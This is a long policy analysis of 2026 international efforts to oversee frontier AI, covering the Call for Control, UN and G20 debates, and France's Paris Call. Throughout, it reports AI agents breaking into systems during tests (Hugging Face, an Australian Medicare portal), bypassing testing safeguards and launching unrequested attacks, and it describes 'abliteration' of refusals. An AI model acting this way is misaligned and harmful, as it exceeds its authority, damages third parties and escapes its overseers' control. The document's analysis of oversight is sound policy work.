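The most demanding form of international oversight is a body that can inspect developers or prohibit some of their activities. No worldwide body has such powers over frontier AI. The EU's AI Office comes closest. It can demand documents, test models and restrict their sale in 27 countries, but a developer can avoid its rules by staying out of the EU market.

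### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the main appeal for oversight, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in New York on 21 September. Stubb published the text with its first signatories.

The heads of state or government of 17 countries signed: Australia, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed for their governments, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so 22 people signed for 20 countries and the Commission. Some reports of "more than 20 countries" probably counted people rather than countries.

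The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of signatories, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. Japan, South Korea and India were also absent. Türkiye's signature is slightly surprising because the country is missing from the published lists for both the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration.

The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and broken into real systems, and that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Eight of the 20 countries are EU members, all of which had signed the Paris statement 19 months earlier. That statement did not mention loss of control.

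They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

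The signatories asked companies for mandatory testing, but a company cannot make testing mandatory for itself. That requires a law, and the signatories did not say who should pass it. EU law already required developers to evaluate the largest models, but most of the countries on the list had no such law.

The proposed institution would serve as a forum for states and a standards body that writes tests. It would also "enable verification", which could mean anything from publishing methods to sending inspectors. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites and account for the material there. They can't close a reactor, but the agency can report states to the UN Security Council for breaking their obligations.

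Hindustan Times notes that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The thresholds may be the hardest part. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability. An event like that might bring governments together under the proposal, but OpenAI had used its own scale. Governments had planned to work on shared thresholds before the Paris summit, but the statement they produced there contains none.

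Campaigners thought the Call was too cautious. In *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the appeals for coordination but wrote that the situation required practical solutions.

### Guterres and Trump at the General Assembly

Guterres welcomed the Call on the day of its launch. A few days earlier, he had named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

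Guterres's own proposal to the General Assembly on 22 September was milder than the institution in the Call. He asked for a "multilateral AI risk management framework" and said the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks (Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026)). He also wanted them to cooperate on testing and evaluating models, according to Min. He urged the United States and China to talk as the United States and the Soviet Union had done during the Cold War. This amounts to a forum with some common standards, and he did not ask in that speech for inspectors or for a power to ban models.

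Later the same day Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That phrase fits the institution in the Call better than the framework Guterres had just described. In the extracts published by RedState, a conservative American site (*Trump*, 2026), his main reason was that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins". He promised to be careful and said the Department of Justice and other law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have to do that", adding that his government had already used the department "very powerfully" on the subject. He may have meant the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, although the Commerce Department imposed those.

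Trump also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, claiming that "the very same people" had predicted everyone would be dead in 12 years, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. This is a poor argument, because the warnings he was answering came partly from the heads of American AI companies, and some of the events they cited had already happened.

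A more serious weakness of relying on the Department of Justice is that American computer crime law mostly covers people who intentionally break into systems, and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, took a position between the Call's signatories and Trump. He said elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about frontier AI, and offered Britain as an "honest broker" on global standards for transparency, access and safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Burnham plans to use the presidency to broker a global agreement. Wanting to act as a broker may have been a reason not to sign the Call, but Burnham will have to persuade a US government that had already asked the G20 for the opposite.

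### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

The Security Council had first discussed the risks of AI in 2023. France chaired the 2026 meeting. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke, as did Yoshua Bengio and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue. A European diplomat told Reuters that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day "trigger a war".

Bengio described a threat that no member of the council "can contain alone", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Sam Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions if AI was to be democratic. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Dario Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better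 systems for evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents.

Companies rarely ask for more international oversight than their own government will accept. The AI companies doing so may believe their own warnings, and they may also want a common standard because it would stop careful developers from losing business to careless ones.

Governments use words like "framework" loosely. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, asked for an international framework to regulate AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. China could do the regulating itself, so his remarks don't show that it would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre.

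Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body. He urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to share good practice with each other. The United States was therefore willing to join a forum, as it confirmed two days later by announcing its dialogue with China. The Security Council can't impose anything stronger on the United States or China because both can veto its resolutions.

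### American policy from New Delhi to the G20

Kratsios had already rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, where the United States signed a declaration that created no institution. The United States also held the 2026 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, so it could shape that group's agenda rather than only reject global governance.

At first the US government seemed to want little on AI at the G20. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’: sources* (Patrick, 2026) cites two negotiators who said that in June the Americans had tried to narrow the leaders' declaration to immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade".

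On 1 September the United States opened a two-day meeting of technology ministers in North Carolina. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*, describes the American aim as stopping members from creating bodies that could write AI rules, rather than proposing its own rules. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety. The same week, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, told G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

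All G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the American text, according to US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under these "Carolina Principles", governments would make rules sector by sector, avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, and consider the cost of delaying new products (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). The principles are non-binding.

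Some participants instead wanted international coordination or oversight. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission cited the recent attacks by AI models and asked for close international coordination, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, raised the need for international standards and oversight. Nvidia's Jensen Huang supported the American position and told governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. The break-in at Hugging Face seven weeks earlier already met that standard for regulation.

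The unanimous endorsement of the Carolina Principles meant less than it seemed to. Nineteen days after the ministers' meeting, leaders or ministers from G20 members Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU signed the Call, which proposes exploring a new international institution. The two texts could be compatible if the Carolina Principles are read as advice about national regulators. But on that reading, Australia departed from the principles on 10 November, when it announced a national regulator for frontier AI. Endorsing them required little of China, which already regulates AI through existing agencies.

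The ministers sent the principles to the leaders for formal adoption at a summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Preparations looked smooth in early October, when Russia's negotiator described the third round of talks on the declaration (Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026)). But the Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, written by the outlet's automated newsroom, reports that foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint text in Atlanta on 31 October. The United States instead issued its own summary, which covered subjects such as supply chains and energy.

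In early December the governments were still arguing over trade, because Washington wanted wording that would legitimise its tariffs. Oskolkova (2026), in *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20*, dates the final negotiations to 11 and 12 December. The leaders had not yet met, so they had not decided whether to adopt the Carolina Principles. If they adopt them, Burnham will begin his search for a global agreement in 2027 with a G20 text that advises against new AI regulators.

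### The argument for an oversight body

Supporters start from the premise that AI risks cross borders. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave this as a reason for signing the Call, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. In 2026, for example, an agent in a test at an American company broke into an Australian government portal, and nobody in Australia had any say over how the company ran that test.

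But domestic law can reduce a risk that crosses borders. If American law required OpenAI to contain its agents, Australians would be safer without any international body. Supporters therefore also need to show that the developers' own governments won't do enough. The lack of an American federal law on frontier safety is good evidence for that, but a government unwilling to regulate its companies at home is also unlikely to let foreigners inspect them. The Call's signatories host few of the leading developers, so an institution without the United States and China could inspect very little.

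Another premise is that no state can verify its rivals' behaviour alone. If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, each would worry that the other was still doing so in secret. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are calculating, so somebody would have to go inside or monitor the chips. A government might admit a neutral inspector more readily than an official from a rival state.

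This is the strongest argument for a body with powers, but it only applies if there is an agreement to verify. China has refused to slow down, and Trump doesn't want to. Verification also doesn't need a worldwide body. The Cold War talks that Guterres recalled were mostly between two governments, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's missile sites directly.

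The comparison with the IAEA is also less helpful than it looks. Inspectors can measure uranium, and a country needs a large plant to enrich it, whereas a thief can copy a finished model's weights onto a few disks. An AI inspectorate could monitor big training runs, which need many chips and a lot of electricity, but it would have much more trouble tracking models after training.

### The argument against one

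Critics say an international body would take too long to create. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate, during which companies can carry on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The UN panel's pace supports his objection. The General Assembly created the panel in 2025, and its first thematic brief came out in September 2026. By contrast, OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after the public release of GPT-5.6.

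Spielkamp wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and to threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. Trump also says existing law enforcement is enough, but he wants to "only encourage" the industry. Spielkamp's advice is good because governments can enforce old laws while they negotiate new ones, but it helps countries such as Kenya less, because their courts have little power over a company in California.

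Critics also fear capture, in which the people a body should control end up controlling it. A powerful government could capture an international body. China wants a world AI organization headquartered in Shanghai, and the North Carolina meeting showed how far a host can shape an international text. Companies could capture one too, because they employ many of the people who understand frontier models. National institutes also face this danger. Lutnick gave CAISI the job of defending American companies against foreign regulation, and few people treat that as a reason to abolish it. A body that published its methods and paid its own testers would be harder to capture.

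Trump's main objection is that states outside an agreement would gain. This is a good argument against a slowdown that only American developers join, but a weak one against reporting incidents or isolating agents properly during tests. It also doesn't apply to a body that both countries join, though nobody has yet found terms they would both accept.

### Which arrangement could have stopped the Hugging Face attack

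During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. More shared scientific research would probably not have prevented this, because Bengio and colleagues had already reported that models were getting better at working autonomously, and OpenAI knew more about its agents than any outside panel did.

A forum for talks between governments would not have prevented the attack either. American agents attacked an American-based company, so there was no foreign government to contact. Such talks would have mattered more if the victim had been a Chinese company.

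Common standards had a better chance of preventing the attack, but only if they covered how to isolate agents and monitor them as they work. The Call's signatories asked for testing before deployment, but the attack happened during a test, and a company could obey a rule requiring such tests and still run them badly. OpenAI now monitors its training runs in real time, which suggests that such monitoring was practical.

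An inspectorate might have checked whether OpenAI met that standard. Its inspectors would have needed access to internal tests and the skill to spot a weak barrier between the agents and the internet. A power to forbid the release of models would not have stopped the attack, because the agents didn't need a public release to carry it out. A threshold set at OpenAI's "Critical" level would not have triggered a meeting of governments in time, because no OpenAI model reached that level until September. An American regulator with the same access could have done the job as well as an international inspectorate.

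Delangue told the Security Council that Hugging Face had used AI to respond to the attack, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr. That supports the case for giving more countries access to advanced models.

Sharing incident reports might have helped before July. The Medicare breach came three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the incidents at Anthropic went back to April. A prompt warning about either would have given OpenAI a reason to check its barriers. But OpenAI did not yet know about the Medicare breach, so it could not have reported it. The Call asked governments to share reports of serious incidents but did not ask companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice such incidents.

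## France's 2026 initiative on independent testing and incident reporting

France did not sign the September appeal for international oversight. Its officials were instead trying to persuade the G7 to test frontier models together and share information about incidents. When the United States refused, President Macron took the same ideas to another group of governments and to AI companies. On 9 November 2026, they agreed on the Paris Call, a non-binding declaration on AI safety and security.

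### What testing and reporting require

Independent evaluation means that someone other than the developer tests a model. A serious evaluator needs a version without safeguards, because the public chatbot's answers show little about what the model could do without them. The evaluator also needs enough time and computing power to run that version, and preferably the records of the developer's own tests.

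Evaluators also need agreed methods. If one institute gives a model an hour to break into a simulated network and another gives the same model a week, the first may accurately report that the model failed and the second that it succeeded.

Incident reporting means a developer or a victim tells an authority about a dangerous event involving AI. It needs a threshold for what must be reported, since a company running thousands of agents can't report every odd action. It also needs a recipient who will read reports promptly. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went to an inbox where nobody read it promptly.

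Testers can only look for dangers they have thought of, so incident reports are partly a check on the tests.

### INESIA

France's testing body is INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. The government announced it on 31 January 2025, days before the Paris summit. TRT Global's *Emmanuel Macron veut une Europe leader de l'IA* describes it as a federation of four existing public bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of experts on digital regulation. The national defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry run it jointly. INESIA has no regulatory powers, so it can't make a developer hand over a model.

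The combination of members makes sense because ANSSI knows how attackers work and a measurement laboratory knows how to design repeatable tests. But it is unclear how much money and staff time the four members give to INESIA, or how many frontier models it has tested. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. A budget figure for INESIA would help show whether it can do more than coordinate its members' existing work.

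For the 2025 summit, the French agency ANSSI concluded in *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) that ordinary cyberattacks, such as hijacking an administrator's account, were still the most credible threat to systems that include AI. It also described three attacks specific to AI, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, extracts confidential information from a model, or alters an input to fool it, for instance by changing a bank transfer so that a fraud detector lets it through. All three target the AI system. An institute needs quite different tests to find out whether a model might carry out an attack itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

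### The G7 proposal and the American refusal

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and focused at first on protecting children online. The group's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and adopted their first common approach to the issue, according to DG Trésor, the French Treasury. They also agreed to discuss AI safety and how to assess the risks of AI, the Greek newspaper To Pontiki reports. At Évian in June, the G7 leaders promised to work more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. But the G7 has no formal powers, as B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) points out, so any further step needed every member's consent.

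Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, tried to get that consent at two ministerial meetings in September and October. She wanted the G7 to set up a high-level group to test the most advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. After the second meeting, held by video on 20 October, France, as chair, published a summary in its own name rather than a joint statement, and the other members had not approved it. According to the summary, ministers had considered closer coordination and the creation of such a group.

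On 4 November Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the attempt had failed. She said the United States was unwilling to issue a joint statement with the other six countries and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. An anonymous White House official told Politico that France had proposed a vaguely defined framework and that the administration feared unnecessary bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). The official said Trump's Super Intelligence Force already brought government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely.

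The complaint about vagueness is fair, because published accounts of the proposal don't specify which models the group would test, who would run the tests, or how the testers would get access. The United States would also have had to contribute more than the others, because American companies make most of the leading models and its own testers could already examine them. But the United States could have proposed a more precise mandate, and there is no sign that it did.

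The American request to wait also shows why France wanted the group. If the other six governments rely on the American assessment, they learn about a danger to their hospitals and banks only when American officials decide to tell them.

Le Hénanff proposed resuming the talks in December, but no report of a new round had appeared by early that month. France has little time left in its G7 presidency, which passes to the United States in January 2027. Le Hénanff also said France would keep promoting the issue in Europe through INESIA and Inria.

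### What the signatories promised in the Paris Call

Five days after Le Hénanff's Senate hearing, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most by video. He seems to have organised the meeting quickly. Jiji Press reported that Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the French invitation had arrived only in the second half of the previous week.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. The declaration is not enforceable in court, but its signatories made commitments on some points and only recognised a need on others.

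| Subject | Who | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks | Governments, researchers and developers | "Committed to establishing", with no date |
| Publication of non-sensitive test results | All signatories | "Agree to publish" in a standard format |
| Compliance with safety standards | All signatories | "Commit to ensure", where national authorities have set or recognised standards |
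| Disclosure of capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | "Commit to disclose" |
| Support for independent evaluation | Developers | A commitment, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Mechanisms for shutting models down | Developers | "Commit to implement" |
| Monitoring and adversarial testing within the company | Developers | "Recognize the importance" |
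| Removal of safeguards from open-weight models | Developers | "Acknowledge the risk" |
| Liability for large-scale damage | Governments | "Recognize the need" for clear laws |
| Incident reports and alerts | Governments, researchers and developers | A general commitment, but only "recognize the value" of common categories and timely reports |
| Secure channels for whistleblowers | Governments | "Commit to offer" |

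The common framework would cover misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as the risks of autonomous models, including loss of control. The signatories want to build on existing work and name the international network of testing institutes as a way to make methods comparable. Britain coordinates that network, according to DSIT, which was the British technology department at the time.

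They also plan a public repository, which could include test protocols, risk assessments and stress test results. This would help countries that can't afford a large institute. Its value depends on who decides which findings are sensitive, which the text leaves open. If developers decide, they could withhold embarrassing results by classifying them as sensitive.

Developers will support independent evaluation only where appropriate and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets an outside institute test its models for a few weeks may not have to change anything. The September appeal, by contrast, asked for mandatory testing before deployment.

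The promise on shutdown mechanisms is more demanding. It covers models "during training and internal use", when the attack on Hugging Face took place, whereas the AI Act may exempt a developer's own tests of an unreleased model. But a company can only stop an agent if it notices that something is wrong, and the developers only recognised the importance of real-time monitoring, without firmly committing to it. The monitoring they described was also of "emergent capabilities" rather than agents' actions. Even a reliable shutdown mechanism would not have stopped the Medicare breach, because OpenAI didn't notice it at the time.

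The developers acknowledged the problem of "abliteration" in open-weight models, a technique that alters a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. They want to address this while keeping the benefits of openness, but did not say how. Mistral and Hugging Face both signed, and a firmer promise might have restricted what they publish.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which summarises the Élysée's announcement, reports that governments committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm. In the text itself, the governments only recognise that laws are needed to do this. For example, if the agent in the Medicare portal had destroyed Australian records, the victims would have had to work out whether to sue in Australia or California, and under which law.

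The passage on incidents specifies no threshold, deadline or recipient for reports. Signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which is less than the working group France had asked the G7 for. The promise to whistleblowers is firmer and could partly make up for these weaknesses. An engineer who sees a company's AI agents misbehaving may be willing to tell the authorities before the company does, if it is safe.

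France has not yet settled its own rules on incident reporting. A bill before its parliament would make about 15,000 organisations report cyber incidents within 24 hours, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for the most critical ones. The EU's deadline for such a law was October 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission took France to court over the delay, and in October the National Assembly's leaders removed the bill from the agenda the day before it was due to be debated, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*. The bill might cover companies that develop AI tools, because a committee extended it to software publishers.

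### Who signed

The best-supported list has six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It appears in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which also lists ten companies and four civil society bodies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan give the same six governments.

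The Dutch government's list names nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It is almost certainly wrong about Japan, since ASCII and El Balad both report that Japan decided not to join. The nine are also the countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, France and eight others, so a Dutch official probably copied the list of participants.

If so, there is no good evidence that Britain or Sierra Leone signed either. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) reports that Andy Burnham joined the call and thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation, but doesn't mention a signature. The declaration is still open to new signatories, so Britain may have signed later or may still sign.

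On 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement that would keep AI under human control, make developers report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants the G20 to agree on this "Manchester Compact" in 2027. His aims are close to Macron's, but the G20 includes both the United States and China, which makes an agreement harder to reach but more valuable.

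US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but neither the United States nor China signed. Germany, which had signed the September appeal, and India are not listed as participants or signatories. They may not have been invited, so their absence is weaker evidence than Japan's decision. France and Canada were the only G7 members to sign. The EU had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan, although its AI Office is the main regulator of frontier models in Europe.

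The five governments that joined France had all backed the September appeal, so France was the only one of the six to change its position. The Call's main achievement was to bring in ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did any Chinese company, although Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments.

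The published texts also differ by one word. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version call for urgent results on transparency, incident reporting, risk management and "verification". The Canadian version omits "verification", perhaps because Ottawa posted an earlier draft. The omission would matter if it were deliberate, because without verification the public must rely on companies' own claims that they are keeping their promises.

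### How the two Paris texts compare

The 2026 Call is mostly about frontier risks, which the 2025 statement did not mention. It describes misuse and loss of control in some detail and gives developers specific tasks. It omits nearly all of the 2025 statement's material on jobs, energy and the concentration of power in a few companies. On open models, it mentions the removal of safeguards as well as the benefits.

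Enforcement has changed much less. The Élysée's announcement of the Call has no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026), and the 2025 statement had no penalties either. But the 2026 promises will be easier to check. A journalist can find out whether OpenAI has published a model's known risks, whereas the 2025 promise to make AI "inclusive" was too vague for anyone to tell whether a country had kept it.

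The number of signatory governments fell from 58 to six. China, India, Germany and Japan are among those that signed the first text but not the second. The short notice and smaller meeting explain some of the drop, but Japan's refusal shows that the content mattered too. France could probably have attracted more signatories by repeating the vague language of 2025, because a government risks little by signing a text that makes no demands.

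### No shared limits on risk

The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), a research and teaching nonprofit, thinks the Call is too weak. As Stanciuc points out, the signatories set no shared limits on risk. Under the Call, governments could publish results like GPT-6 Astra's 29.2% rate of unrequested attacks in British tests, and compare them with results for other models. But the signatories have not agreed what rate is too high, or what a company must do if its model exceeds it.

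CeSIA works on methods for testing how well people can supervise AI, so it would benefit from more demand for them. But its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had pointed out a related gap two years earlier. He said in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Il faut bien avoir à l'esprit* that the AI Act called for extensive tests of the largest models, but nobody had yet defined those tests. CeSIA helped write the Code of Practice, which was meant to help fill that gap. The second Paris text, like the first, contains no shared thresholds.

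The French government has not replied publicly. It could reasonably argue that limits have to come after measurements, because a limit of 5% means nothing until everyone runs the same test. But the signatories gave no date for the common framework, so waiting for it could postpone limits indefinitely. The government could also argue that the signatories promised to follow standards set by national authorities, so any government can introduce its own limits. This argument is weaker for American developers, because the United States has no binding federal safety standards for frontier models.

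The companies accepted a stricter principle for children. Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026) reports that Macron told the newspaper Les Echos they would agree to have models audited and certified before children use them. A separate charter that includes OpenAI and Anthropic provides for independent evaluation and access to data about their models. If companies can accept a check before release for a model that helps children with homework, it is hard to see why they could promise only "appropriate" support for evaluators of a model that might help someone build a weapon.

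### Why France changed its position

In February 2025 Macron warned that Europe might adopt so many rules that it could no longer innovate. In November 2026 he told Les Echos that "we are creating the beginning of regulation of frontier AI". The incidents of 2026, France's dependence on American models, and diplomatic ambition could each explain the change.

The incidents fit the content of the Call best. On the day of the meeting, Macron wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV (2026) that AI's rapid progress brings real risks to collective security and that "we have already seen it". In September his foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, had told the UN Security Council about frontier models with capabilities no one had anticipated. In October Macron devoted a whole meeting of his defence council to AI, which the Élysée ranked with nuclear and space matters as a strategic field. The promise to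 be able to shut down models during internal use also looks like a response to the attack on Hugging Face. But G7 ministers had agreed in May, before the attack, to discuss AI safety, so the incidents probably strengthened an existing interest rather than creating one.

France wanted shared tests and wasn't satisfied with American ones because it depends on American models. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, reports that AI companies asked for global rules at Évian while American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules. The United States had just cut off two models, and in the autumn it asked France to wait for an American assessment. But the Call does little to reduce France's dependence, because French evaluators will still get only the access that American companies choose to give them.

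Diplomacy explains the initiative's timing and form. France held the G7 presidency all year and chaired the Security Council in September, and the Paris Peace Forum gave Macron an audience the day after the meeting. Because the G7 route was blocked, he signed up companies directly, which let him get promises from American developers without their government's consent. He also said he wanted to push "the Americans, the Canadians, and the others" to follow European regulation. But if Macron had wanted only a diplomatic success, he would probably have chosen a text that more governments could sign.

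The three explanations are compatible, but the incidents seem the most important because they explain why France included subjects in 2026 that it had left out in 2025. Macron told Les Echos that the framework should deal with risks to children, democratic security and national security. He didn't mention loss of control separately, although the text his government published that day includes it.

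France still promotes AI adoption alongside its work on safety. The Call's signatories say they want to lay the foundations for "safe adoption". At a Paris business event in early December, Macron urged companies to adopt AI as fast as possible, and Alliancy's *Emmanuel Macron presse les entreprises d'adopter l'IA* (2026) found that his underlying message had not changed.
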